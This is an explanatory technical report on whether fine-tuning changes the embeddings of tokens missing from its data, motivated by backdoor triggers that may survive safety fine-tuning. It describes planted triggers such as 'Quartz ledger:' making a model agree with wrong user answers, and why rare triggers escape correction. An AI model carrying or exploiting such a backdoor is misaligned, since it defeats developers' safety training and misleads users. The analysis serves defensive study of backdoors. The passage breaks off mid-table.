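# How fine-tuning updates the embeddings of tokens that its data do not contain

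## What are token embeddings, and why ask which of them fine-tuning changes?

A token is a piece of text, such as a word or part of a word, and its embedding is the list of numbers that a language model stores for it. The model learns an embedding for every token in its vocabulary during training. Fine-tuning, a later and much shorter round of training on new data, adjusts the embeddings again, but unevenly. A token that the new data do not contain may keep exactly the same embedding.

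This matters for AI safety because an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only when a particular rare phrase appears in its input. People who later fine-tune the model for safety will usually not know the phrase, so their data will not include it. Whether fine-tuning can still change the embeddings of the phrase's tokens depends on a few details of the model and the training procedure.

### From text to prediction

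A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. These pieces are called tokens, and the fixed list of all of them is the vocabulary. English tokens are mostly whole words, but longer or rarer words are split into several tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German word "Energieinhalt" (energy content), which takes three tokens. The vocabularies of the models examined in *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) range from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 256,000 for Google's Gemma.

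Each token has a number, which picks out one row of a table called the input embedding matrix. The chapter *Transformers*, from an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives the phrase "thanks for all the" the token numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, so the model fetches those four rows. Each is called the token's input row and is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) studied a model of 1.1 billion weights whose table has 32,768 rows of 2,048 entries each, about 67 million numbers in all.

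The lookup happens once. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDE* that a standard model then discards the token's number. Anything the network computes about which token stood at a given place must therefore come through that token's input row.

The network's layers use the input rows to compute a new vector at each position, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The last layer's output vector is called the hidden state. The model turns it into a prediction using the output matrix, or unembedding matrix, which also has one row per token. It multiplies the hidden state by a token's output row, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's score, or logit. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. Because that sum covers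 the whole vocabulary, every token's score affects every prediction, even if the token never appears.

Some models, called tied models, use a single matrix for both jobs, so a token's input row and output row are the same numbers. Untied models keep two matrices. According to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, the Gemma models and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion weights are tied, while the larger Qwen3 models, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 291 repositories of openly released models and found that 101 were tied and 190 untied.

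### How training changes the numbers

Training measures a language model's error with the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.33 gives a loss of about 1.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

The adjustable numbers in the model, embedding entries included, are its weights. The gradient of the loss holds one number per weight, which tells how steeply the loss rises when that weight alone increases a little. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the simplest training rule:

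new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of each step. Each step uses only a batch, a small sample of the training text, and the loss is averaged over the predictions in that batch.

Jurafsky and Martin define fine-tuning as taking a pretrained model and training it further on new data. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens of general text, and fine-tuning uses far fewer. Safety fine-tuning uses examples of the behavior developers want, such as refusals of dangerous requests, or pairs of answers in which people marked the better one.

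### Backdoors and the worry about rare triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular token or phrase switches on. The token or phrase is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, an attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. The resulting model says Lima when a user suggests Quito, but says Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model's ordinary answers contain no clue to the phrase, so a tester would have to guess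 it.

Fine-tuning such a model on clean data may not disable its triggers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) made an early version of this argument in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They planted triggers in BERT, a language model that was then a standard starting point for text classifiers, and fine-tuned it to sort film reviews into positive and negative. In one example, the finished classifier gave a negative review a 0.10% chance of being positive, but a 100% chance when the meaningless token "cf" was inserted.

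They chose an uncommon token as the trigger because a common word such as "the" would set off the payload by accident, and ordinary fine-tuning would probably overwrite the word's association with the payload. An uncommon token rarely appears in the fine-tuning data, so they expected its embedding to receive almost no gradient and change very little. Broadly similar results have continued to appear for larger models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that kept high activation rates after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

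The worry is that fine-tuning on safety data without the trigger leaves the trigger's input row as the attacker made it, so that whatever the row contributes to the payload goes uncorrected. Whether the row changes can be calculated from the training setup, but whether the payload survives has to be tested by experiment, because fine-tuning also changes the layers that process the row.

### A toy model

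An example with four tokens and two-entry embedding rows is small enough to work out by hand. Let the vocabulary be "red", "green", "blue" and "ledger", and let the fine-tuning text be "red green blue" repeated many times. In this text, "green" follows "red", "blue" follows "green" and "red" follows "blue". The token "ledger" is absent, so it is never an input or a prediction target. The model is untied and has no layers between its input and output matrices, so the hidden state is just the input row of the last token read. This leaves out how a real network uses context, but keeps the two matrices whose rows we are asking about.

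The table below gives the starting values. The four probability columns show what the model predicts after it reads the token on the left.

| Token | Input row | Output row | Next: red | Next: green | Next: blue | Next: ledger | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.1, −2.0) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.08 | green |
| green | (0.0, 1.0) | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | blue |
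| blue | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.2, 1.0) | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | red |
| ledger | (−1.0, −1.0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 | not in the data |

In the top line, the hidden state after "red" is (1.0, 0.0). The score of "green" is therefore 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.0 × 0.0 = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.1 for "red", 1.2 for "blue" and −0.5 for "ledger". Jurafsky and Martin use these four scores to illustrate the softmax. Raising e to each score gives 2.46 for "green", 1.11 for "red", 3.32 for "blue" and 0.61 for "ledger", which add up to 7.49. The probability of "green", the correct token, is 2.46 / 7.49, or 0.33, which gives a loss of 1.11. The model wrongly gives "blue" the highest probability.

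One can find the gradient for a weight by changing the weight slightly and measuring the change in the loss. Raising the first entry of the input row of "red" from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the loss on this prediction by about 0.001, a slope of −0.098. Raising the second entry from 0.00 to 0.01 instead increases the loss by about 0.001, a slope of 0.108. So the gradient for this row is (−0.098, 0.108). With a batch of this one prediction and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves the row from (1.0, 0.0) to (1.010, −0.011). That change alone raises the probability of "green" from 0.328 to 0.329. SGD also adjusts the output rows in the same step, and many such steps teach the model the sequence.

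The model never looks up the input row of "ledger" while it processes this text, so changing that row has no effect on the loss. Its gradient is zero, and after a thousand steps of SGD the row is still (−1.0, −1.0). The output row of "ledger" does change, because the model gives "ledger" a probability of 0.08 after "red", where the correct value is 0, and the training rule adjusts the output row to reduce that error.

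The last line of the table can represent a backdoor in which "ledger" is the trigger and "red" is the payload, with a probability of 0.67 that "red" follows "ledger". That probability is computed from the input row of "ledger" and all four output rows. Fine-tuning changes the output rows but not the input row, so the probability can drift even though the data never mention "ledger", but nothing in the data pushes it towards any particular value.

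### Realistic sizes

Toy numbers show the direction of a change but not its realistic scale, and several of the effects discussed here depend on how large a step is compared with the weight it changes. To make sizes comparable, this report uses one standard case, called the reference run, with 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00002 and embedding entries of size about 0.03. Real fine-tunes are similar. Kurita and colleagues used the same learning rate but lowered it during the run. Santillana ran 2,202 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 on a model whose median embedding entry had a size of 0.0359.

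Under SGD, an entry whose gradient stayed at 1 throughout the reference run would move by 1,000 × 0.00002 = 0.02, about two thirds of its size. An entry whose gradient stayed at 0.001 would move by 0.00002, less than a thousandth of its size.

A run of this length will also miss many tokens by chance, which gives an attacker who wants an absent trigger many to choose from. Jaiswal and colleagues note that the most frequent 1% of tokens make up roughly 80% of text, and the rarest token in their example corpus of Wikipedia articles has a frequency of about one in 120 million. They expect such a token's embedding to receive about 1,660 updates over their pretraining run of 200 billion tokens. Their batches hold 16,384 tokens, so 1,000 steps at that batch size would cover some 16 million. At the same frequency, the token would appear 0.14 times on average, so most such runs would not contain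 it.

### The short answer

Under SGD with untied matrices, the input row of an absent token does not move at all. Liu and colleagues put the contrast in terms of gradients: the input row of a token that never appears receives exactly zero, while its output row receives a non-zero gradient at every step. This is a narrow setting, and most real fine-tunes depart from it in at least one respect:

- In a tied model the two rows are the same numbers, so the gradient meant for the output row moves the input row as well.
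- Adam, the optimiser that most developers use in place of plain SGD, works from running averages of past gradients. It can go on moving a row after the token's last appearance, and it can turn very small gradients into steps of ordinary size.
- Weight decay, a rule that pulls weights towards zero, can shrink a row that receives no gradient. Land and Bartolo name it as the only thing that affects the input row of an untied model on steps where the token does not appear in the input.
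- Low-precision storage works the other way. When a step is smaller than the gap between two numbers that the format can hold, rounding discards it, and a row that did receive a gradient may come through unchanged.

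## Why does a token absent from the data leave its input row without a gradient?

In an untied model, a token's input row can affect the loss only when the token is looked up, so the row of a token absent from the data gets a zero gradient. This holds whatever the model's layers compute and whichever loss the developers choose.

### The lookup as a matrix product

Suppose a batch of text is written as a table X, with one line for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Every line has a 1 in the column of the token that stands at that position and 0 everywhere else, a pattern known as one-hot. Multiplying X by the input embedding matrix E copies out the right rows:

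H = X E

H holds one input vector per position. The rest of the network uses only H, so the loss depends on E only through H. Training software works backwards from the loss through the layers and obtains, for each position t, a vector g(t) that tells how the loss responds to small changes in the input vector at t. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix G, and the chain rule gives the gradient for the embedding matrix:

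gradient of E = Xᵀ G

Here Xᵀ is X with its lines and columns exchanged. For a single token v, the formula reads:

gradient of row v = sum of g(t) over all positions t where v stands

If v does not appear in the batch, its column in X is all zeros, so the sum has no terms and the gradient for its row is zero. Jaiswal and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix, arguing that the loss depends on a token's embedding only through the positions where the token appears.

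The result applies to each batch separately, so a token that occurs in only one batch has a zero gradient in all the others. Common adjustments, such as averaging gradients over several computers or scaling down large gradients, keep a zero gradient at zero. Adding random noise to the gradients, as some privacy-preserving training methods do, would make it nonzero.

### One batch of the toy model

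Take the toy model from the previous section and a batch made of the text "red green blue red green". The model makes four predictions, and it reads "red" twice. In this model, the gradient arriving at a position is the sum of all four output rows, each multiplied by the token's predicted probability minus its target (1 for the correct token and 0 for the others). After "red", where "green" is correct, this gives:

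0.1475 × (0.1, −2.0) − 0.6717 × (0.9, 0.0) + 0.4432 × (1.2, 1.0) + 0.0810 × (−0.5, −0.5) = (−0.098, 0.108)

These are the slopes that the previous section found by changing the row slightly. The same calculation at each position gives:

| Position | Token read | Correct next token | Gradient arriving there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | green | (−0.098, 0.108) |
| 2 | green | blue | (−0.332, −0.519) |
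| 3 | blue | red | (0.286, 1.218) |
| 4 | red | green | (−0.098, 0.108) |

The gradient for each row is the sum of the vectors at that token's positions, divided by four because the loss is an average over four predictions. The last column shows the row after one step of SGD with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Input row | Positions | Gradient | Row after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 and 4 | (−0.049, 0.054) | (1.005, −0.005) |
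| green | 2 | (−0.083, −0.130) | (0.008, 1.013) |
| blue | 3 | (0.072, 0.304) | (0.493, −0.530) |
| ledger | none | (0, 0) | (−1.0, −1.0) |

These calculations all use the output row of "ledger" but never its input row. The two occurrences of "red" contribute the same vector only because the toy model ignores context. In a real network, the two vectors would differ and could partly cancel.

### What counts as occurring

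A position contributes to the gradient if a prediction counted in the loss depends on it. In a left-to-right language model, that prediction is made at the same position or a later one.

Developers often fine-tune on pairs of prompts and answers and compute the loss on the answers alone. The prompt tokens are then never targets, but their input rows still get gradients because the attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, which makes the predictions in the answer depend on the prompt.

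A token's input row can receive a gradient even when the loss ignores the prediction made directly after that token. To show this, we can change the toy model so that the hidden state is the average of the input rows read so far, as a crude stand-in for attention. The text is "ledger red green", and only the prediction of "green" counts towards the loss. The hidden state is the average of (−1.0, −1.0) and (1.0, 0.0), which is (0.0, −0.5), and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.18. The gradient for the hidden state is (−0.676, −0.976). The input rows of "ledger" and "red" each receive half of it, (−0.338, −0.488), so the row of "ledger" moves.

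The same rule settles several other cases:

| Where the token stands | Gradient for its input row? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In the rejected answer of a preference pair | Yes | The loss compares the two answers, so the model reads both |
| In text that the model writes during reinforcement learning | Yes, if more text follows | The model trains on its own output, so a token can occur without being in any dataset file |
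| At the end of a sequence | No | No prediction that counts comes at or after this position |
| In text beyond the length limit | No | The software cuts it off before the model reads it |

Padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to a common length, is a special case because some embedding layers do not update its row. According to the documentation of one such layer on GitHub, the row of the designated padding token stays fixed during training.

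### Checking tokens, not words

A trigger phrase can be missing from the data while some of its tokens are present. In Khilar's trigger "Quartz ledger:", the colon occurs in almost any fine-tuning dataset, and "ledger" probably occurs in one about accounting. Fine-tuning will update those tokens' rows even if the full phrase never appears. But the gradients come from ordinary uses of the tokens, so they reflect what helps to predict ordinary text and don't directly correct what the model does after the whole phrase.

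A token can also be absent from data that contain its word. Many tokenizers assign different tokens to a word after a space and to the same word at the start of a line, and capital letters can change the split too. A text search may therefore find "ledger" hundreds of times even though the trigger's token never occurs.

One can reliably find the tokens whose input rows get no gradient by running the model's own tokenizer over the final training text, including system prompts and the markers that separate conversation turns, and counting how often each token ID occurs at a position that contributes to the loss. The tokens with a count of zero get no gradient. A defender can make this list without knowing the trigger, although it will usually be long.

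### Absent tokens and rare tokens

A rare token differs from an absent one in that its row does move, if only on a few steps. Suppose a token makes up a fraction f of all text and each batch holds N tokens. If every position is an independent draw, a batch misses the token with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The expected number of batches that contain it is therefore

number of steps × (1 − (1 − f)ᴺ)

which is close to steps × f × N when f × N is small. The table applies this formula, which Jaiswal and colleagues also use, to 1,000 steps with their batch size of 16,384 tokens.

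| Frequency of the token | Expected occurrences | Expected batches containing it | Chance that it never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16,384 | 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 164 | 151 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 16.4 | 16.3 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 1 in 120 million | 0.14 | 0.14 | 87% |

Tokens in real text are spread less evenly than the formula assumes. A surname may occur thirty times in one document and nowhere else. A given number of occurrences therefore usually falls into fewer batches than the formula predicts, and the chance of missing the token altogether is higher.

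Long texts also leave out many tokens. Jaiswal and colleagues ran the Llama 3 tokenizer over about 120 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and found only 65,569 of its 128,256 vocabulary entries. Training on all of this text would give no gradient to almost half of the input rows. About three in ten of the tokens that did occur appeared 20 times or fewer, so a run of 1,000 steps would contain such a token fewer than three times on average.

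The same researchers also derive a limit on how much gradient a rare token can accumulate compared with a common one. They square the length of the gradient for a token's row at each step and add up the squares over the run. The expected total for the rare token, divided by that for the common token, is at most

(f × N × G²) / (κ × g²)

where f is the frequency of the rare token and κ is the probability that a batch contains the common one. G² is the largest squared gradient that a row can get in one batch, and g² is the smallest that the common token's row gets in a batch containing it. The number of steps cancels out, so the limit applies to a short fine-tune as well as to a long pretraining run.

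Jaiswal and colleagues give a limit of 10⁻⁵ for a rare token with a frequency of 1 in 120 million and a common one with a frequency of 1 in 120, assuming that G² is ten times g². That figure is too small because their simplification replaces κ, a probability that cannot exceed 1, with the common token's frequency times N, a product that equals 136 here. The unsimplified formula gives 1.4 × 10⁻³. The gap between the tokens is still wide, but it is narrower than the gap in their frequencies because a common token that occurs 136 times in a batch still gets only one update from it.

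### Measurements in trained models

*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021) reports an early measurement of how unevenly embeddings move during training. It trained code2seq, a model that predicts the name of a Java method from its body, from scratch with random initial embeddings. By the end of training, the embeddings of frequent tokens had moved furthest, and about 90% of all embeddings were "virtually unchanged". The vocabulary was drawn from the training data, so the result mainly concerns rare tokens rather than absent ones. It still shows that much of an embedding matrix can stay near its starting values even when training lasts long enough to produce a working model.

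Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning in chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*. They pretrained the MIST family of models on organic molecules written as text, so many tokens in the vocabulary, including those for many metals, rarely or never appeared in the pretraining data. Weight decay shrank the embeddings of these tokens towards zero, as Liu and colleagues also observed in released language models.

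Wadell and colleagues then fine-tuned MIST on several datasets and found that the largest changes in the embeddings matched the differences between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on transition-metal compounds, the tokens for those metals formed two clusters, one for the left side of the periodic table's transition-metal block and one for the right. Fine-tuning on FreeSolv, where elements such as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen are common, arranged the tokens for those elements instead.

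This is what the derivation predicts. The setting suits the question because the fine-tuned models predict chemical properties through a small added network and do not score the vocabulary, so an embedding gets a gradient only when the model reads its token. But the evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, which can distort distances. It shows that tokens new to the model moved in a meaningful way, but not that the rows of absent tokens stayed exactly where they were.

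### Fine-tuning with LoRA

All of this assumes that fine-tuning can change the embedding matrix. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to save memory, it usually cannot. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to selected layers. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for its PEFT fine-tuning library, the default settings add adapters only to the attention mechanism's query and value layers. Every input row then stays fixed, even for tokens that occur in every batch. Adding the trigger to the training data would therefore not change its input rows, and any correction would have to happen in the layers that process them.

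Developers who want to train embeddings with PEFT can train the whole matrix, train only the rows of tokens they name, or put an adapter on the matrix. The derivation above applies unchanged if they train the whole matrix. If they use an adapter, what happens to the embeddings of absent tokens depends on how the software initialises the adapter.

An embedding adapter consists of two factors. Factor A has one short column of numbers for each token, and factor B is a matrix that all tokens share. The change to a token's input row is

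change to row v = scale × B × (column v of A)

where the scale is a fixed number. The lookup argument applies to A: the column of an absent token gets no gradient and keeps its starting value. B, on the other hand, gets gradients from every token that does occur.

One of the two factors normally starts at zero, so that the adapter has no effect before training begins. If A starts at zero, the column of an absent token remains zero, and so does its product with B, however much B changes. Weight decay cannot change the row either, because the original matrix is frozen and shrinking a column of zeros has no effect. If B starts at zero and A at random values, an absent token starts with a non-zero column, so its row changes as soon as training on other tokens changes B.

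The toy model can illustrate the second case with an adapter whose A has one number per token, starting at 0.5 for "red", −0.3 for "green", 0.8 for "blue" and 0.4 for "ledger". B starts at (0, 0), and the scale is 1. One step on the earlier batch, with the same learning rate of 0.1, moves B to (−0.006, −0.031). The input row of "ledger" changes by 0.4 times B's change, from (−1.0, −1.0) to about (−1.002, −1.012). The direction of the row's change comes entirely from the other three tokens, and its size depends on the arbitrary starting value of 0.4.

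PEFT initializes the embedding adapter's factor A to zeros and draws factor B from a normal distribution. Its test file (*Ramzes / tests /test_initialization.py*, a user's copy on Hugging Face) checks for this, and for the reverse in ordinary linear layers, where A is random and B is zero. The documentation describes only the initialization for linear layers, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect absent rows to drift.

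Microsoft's original LoRA code also sets A to zero for embeddings, as a copy published by the chip company Cerebras shows. A GitHub user, awgu (2023), in *[Minor] Possible typos in weight initialization*, noted that this reverses the description in the LoRA paper and offered to correct it. The choice may matter little for performance, but swapping the two factors would change the rows of absent tokens.

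The result for PEFT also depends on keeping the input and output sides separate. By default, PEFT treats an adapter on the input embeddings as separate even in a tied model, so the input rows of absent tokens still stay fixed. If an optional setting is used to tie the adapters as well, the columns of A also get gradients from the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary at every prediction.

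## What happens when the output layer uses the same matrix?

In a tied model, the row of an absent token does get a gradient, because the model scores every token at every prediction. Under plain SGD, this gradient moves the row only a tiny amount. If the token is a backdoor trigger, the update makes the model less likely to write it, but carries no information about what the model should do after reading it.

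### The gradient for an output row

The next-token loss at one position can be written in terms of the scores:

loss = ln(sum of e^score over the whole vocabulary) − score of the correct token

If the score of token i rises by a small amount, the first term rises by pᵢ times that amount, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. The second term changes only if i is the correct token, in which case it lowers the loss by the full amount. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is therefore pᵢ − yᵢ, where the target yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.

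The score is the product of the hidden state h and the token's output row, so changing one entry of the row changes the score in proportion to the matching entry of h. Averaging over all the predictions that count towards the loss gives the softmax gradient:

gradient of output row i = average over positions of (pᵢ − yᵢ) × h

Where token i is the correct answer, pᵢ − yᵢ is negative. SGD subtracts the gradient, so it moves the token's row towards the hidden state and raises the token's score in similar contexts. At every other position, pᵢ − yᵢ is positive and SGD moves the row away from the hidden state. An absent token is never the correct answer, so its row is only moved away. Together, these updates move it away from an average of the hidden states, weighted by the token's predicted probability at each position.

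In the untied toy model, with the batch "red green blue red green", the probabilities of "ledger" at the four positions are 0.081, 0.136, 0.153 and 0.081. The gradient for its output row is

¼ × [0.081 × (1, 0) + 0.136 × (0, 1) + 0.153 × (0.5, −0.5) + 0.081 × (1, 0)] = (0.060, 0.015)

One step of SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the output row from (−0.5, −0.5) to (−0.506, −0.501). The input row stays at (−1.0, −1.0).

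### Both parts in one row

A tied model has one row for both jobs, and its gradient is the sum of the two we have derived:

gradient of shared row v = (1/T) × [sum of g(t) over positions where v stands + sum of (pᵥ − yᵥ) × h over all counted positions]

T is the number of predictions that count toward the loss, and g(t) is the gradient arriving at the input of position t, as in the earlier toy table. The first sum is the input part, and the second is the output part. For an absent token, the input part is zero.

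To see both at work, we can tie the toy model by dropping its output matrix and using the input rows for scoring too. This changes the starting probabilities. "Ledger" now gets 0.064 after "red", 0.078 after "green" and 0.204 after "blue". The same batch and learning rate give:

| Shared row | Input part | Output part | Total gradient | Row after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (0.277, −0.517) | (0.154, 0.136) | (0.431, −0.381) | (0.957, 0.038) |
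| green | (−0.075, 0.234) | (−0.397, 0.129) | (−0.473, 0.363) | (0.047, 0.964) |
| blue | (−0.175, −0.062) | (0.186, −0.260) | (0.011, −0.322) | (0.499, −0.468) |
| ledger | (0, 0) | (0.058, −0.006) | (0.058, −0.006) | (−1.006, −0.999) |

The row for "ledger" has moved, although the token does not appear in the text. Apart from rounding, the output column adds up to zero, because the probabilities at each position sum to one and so do the targets. The combined movement of the absent tokens' rows through the output layer is therefore equal and opposite to that of the other tokens' rows.

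If developers compute the loss only on answers, a token that appears only in prompts is never a target. Its shared row therefore gets the same push from the output layer as an absent token's row, plus the usual input gradient because the model reads the token.

### How small the push is

The toy model gives "ledger" a probability of several percent. A real model with a large vocabulary gives most tokens far less. If its predictions are well calibrated, a token's average probability equals its frequency, so 0.0000001 is a reasonable value for a token that makes up one in ten million tokens of ordinary text. In the reference run, with a hidden-state entry that stays at 1, the matching entry of the row moves by

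1,000 × 0.00002 × 0.0000001 × 1 = 0.000000002

That is about one part in 15 million of an entry of size 0.03. The movement grows in proportion to the probability:

| Average probability of the absent token | Movement of one entry | Share of an entry of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.000000002 | 0.000007% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000002 | 0.0007% |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.07% |
| 0.015 | 0.0003 | 1% |

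Few absent tokens can reach the average probability of 0.015 in the last line. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 66 tokens could reach it, and the model would then be assigning nearly all its probability to tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data.

The effect on predictions is just as small. If the hidden state has 2,048 entries of size 1 and does not change, the thousand steps lower the token's score by 0.000004.

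A single occurrence of a token changes its row much more than a step in which the token is absent. When a token is the correct answer once in a batch of 16,384 predictions, its row gets a pull of about 1/16,384, or 0.00006, times the hidden state. An absent token with a probability of 0.0000001 would have to be pushed for about 600 steps to match that.

These figures hold for plain SGD with exact arithmetic. Adam can make the updates several orders of magnitude larger. Low-precision storage can discard them, so even a tied embedding table may be almost unchanged after fine-tuning.

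### Why absent rows move together

Each absent token's row moves away from its own weighted average of the hidden states, but these averages tend to be similar because hidden states share a large component. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh, which found that the vectors inside BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 point in some directions more than others at every layer.

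For example, three positions might have hidden states (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), where the first entry is the common component. If one absent token has probabilities of 2, 1 and 1 ten-millionths at these positions, and another has 1, 2 and 1 ten-millionths, their gradients are (12, 1) and (12, −1), up to a shared factor. The cosine similarity of these gradients is 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Without the common component, the hidden states would be (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the gradients would point in opposite directions.

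The rows of absent tokens therefore tend to shift together, although under SGD the rows of more probable tokens shift further. A common shift preserves the differences between rows, so most of what distinguishes a trigger's row from those of its absent neighbours remains. Over a long pretraining run, shared updates and weight decay can together bring the rows of unseen tokens close to a single vector.

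### Losses that remove or reverse the push

The output part of the gradient exists only if the loss contains a softmax over the vocabulary. Many early backdoor studies, including one by Kurita and colleagues, fine-tuned BERT as a classifier. BERT was tied in pretraining, but a classifier replaces the layer that scores the vocabulary with a small new layer, the classification head. The row of an absent token then gets exactly zero gradient, as in an untied model. Kurita and colleagues' reasoning about rare triggers therefore does not carry over directly to a tied chat model fine-tuned to write text.

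Label smoothing can reverse the direction in which an absent token's row moves. It takes a little of the target probability away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary, to discourage overconfident predictions. With a smoothing mass of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, each token gets a target of at least 0.000002, so the factor for an absent token becomes pᵢ − 0.000002. When the token's probability is below that target, SGD pulls its row towards the hidden states instead of pushing it away. For a token with a probability of 0.0000001, the pull is 19 times as strong as the push would be without smoothing, though in the reference run it still moves an entry by only 0.00000004. Smoothing also makes the rows of absent tokens move more alike. Because these tokens' probabilities are tiny compared with the fixed target, nearly all of their rows move towards the plain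 average of the hidden states.

In preference and reinforcement training, each position has a weight w that says how strongly to encourage the sampled text:

gradient of output row i = average over positions of w × (pᵢ − yᵢ) × h

The weight is negative for a rejected answer or a sample that earned a low reward. Making the sampled tokens less likely frees probability for all the others, so SGD pulls absent rows towards the hidden states. In a preference pair, the push from one answer and the pull from the other partly cancel. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) in the preferred answer and (3, −1) in the rejected one, with weights of 1 and −1 and the same probability p for the absent token. The gradients for that token's row sum to p × (0, 2), because the component shared by the two hidden states cancels. This makes the absent rows less likely to move in the same direction.

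Some models, such as Google's Gemma 4, also limit their scores with a soft cap, a smooth function that in Gemma 4 keeps every score between −30 and 30. The cap multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − (capped score / 30)². For an absent token with a capped score of −15, the factor is 0.75, so the cap weakens the push without reversing it.

### Which models are tied

Tying saves memory, which matters most in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that in Pythia, a family of untied research models, the input and output matrices hold 73.4% of the weights in the 70-million-parameter model but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. This helps explain why only the smaller Qwen3 models are tied.

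Other families broadly follow the same pattern. Shravan lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, so the small Llama 3.2 models differ from the larger Llama 3 models, which are untied. Gemma is an exception because its large models are tied too. Meta's documentation for its fairseq2 library describes four sizes of Gemma 4, the largest with 30.7 billion weights, and all of them are tied.

Large open models from China are mostly untied:

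- **DeepSeek V4:** The configuration class in NVIDIA's documentation has tying switched off by default, and a configuration for the Flash version uploaded to Hugging Face has the same setting.
- **Qwen3.5-9B:** The developers' own configuration file on Hugging Face gives untied matrices and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens.
- **Kimi K2.5:** A copy of the configuration on Hugging Face is untied as well.

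Newer releases probably continue this, but the setting can change between versions. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, uses the Qwen 3.5 architecture, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Moonshot AI has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Anyone who fine-tunes such a model can check "tie_word_embeddings" in its configuration file. Loading the model and checking whether the two matrices share memory is safer, because the training software may have separated them.

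### Output gradients in pretraining

Lopardo and colleagues measured how much the input and output layers each contribute to the gradient of a tied matrix. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from scratch and recorded the two contributions separately for the first 1,000 steps. The output layer contributed about 70% of the total gradient norm and the input layer about 30%.

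The trained matrices reflect this imbalance. The researchers compared the tied OLMo-1B with a later, untied version, using a fitted linear map to align the two models' embedding spaces. The tied rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output rows, but only 0.53 with its input rows. In similar comparisons for Qwen3 and an older pair of models, the tied rows were also closer to the output rows.

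To test whether the gradients caused the resemblance, the researchers retrained the tied model with the input part of the gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied model's input rows was 0.222, up from 0.216 without the scaling, and similarity to its output rows was 0.369, down from 0.384. Both changes fit the researchers' explanation, but they are small and each setting had only one run.

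The 70% figure is an average over the whole matrix. For an absent token, the entire gradient comes from the matrix's use in the output layer. The figure also doesn't measure how far that token's row will move during fine-tuning. A newly initialised model spreads its probability almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each gets about 0.00002. That is 200 times the value assumed in the reference run, so the gradients on absent tokens are much larger at the start of pretraining than in a later fine-tune.

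An older experiment isolated the push itself. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, trained a six-layer model with 42 million weights on Wikipedia text and labelled the least frequent 20% of its vocabulary as rare. They split the softmax gradient of each rare row into three parts:

| Part | Correct token at the position | Effect on the rare row |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | the rare token itself | pulls it towards the hidden state |
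| (b) | a token that is not rare | pushes it away |
| (c) | a different rare token | pushes it away |

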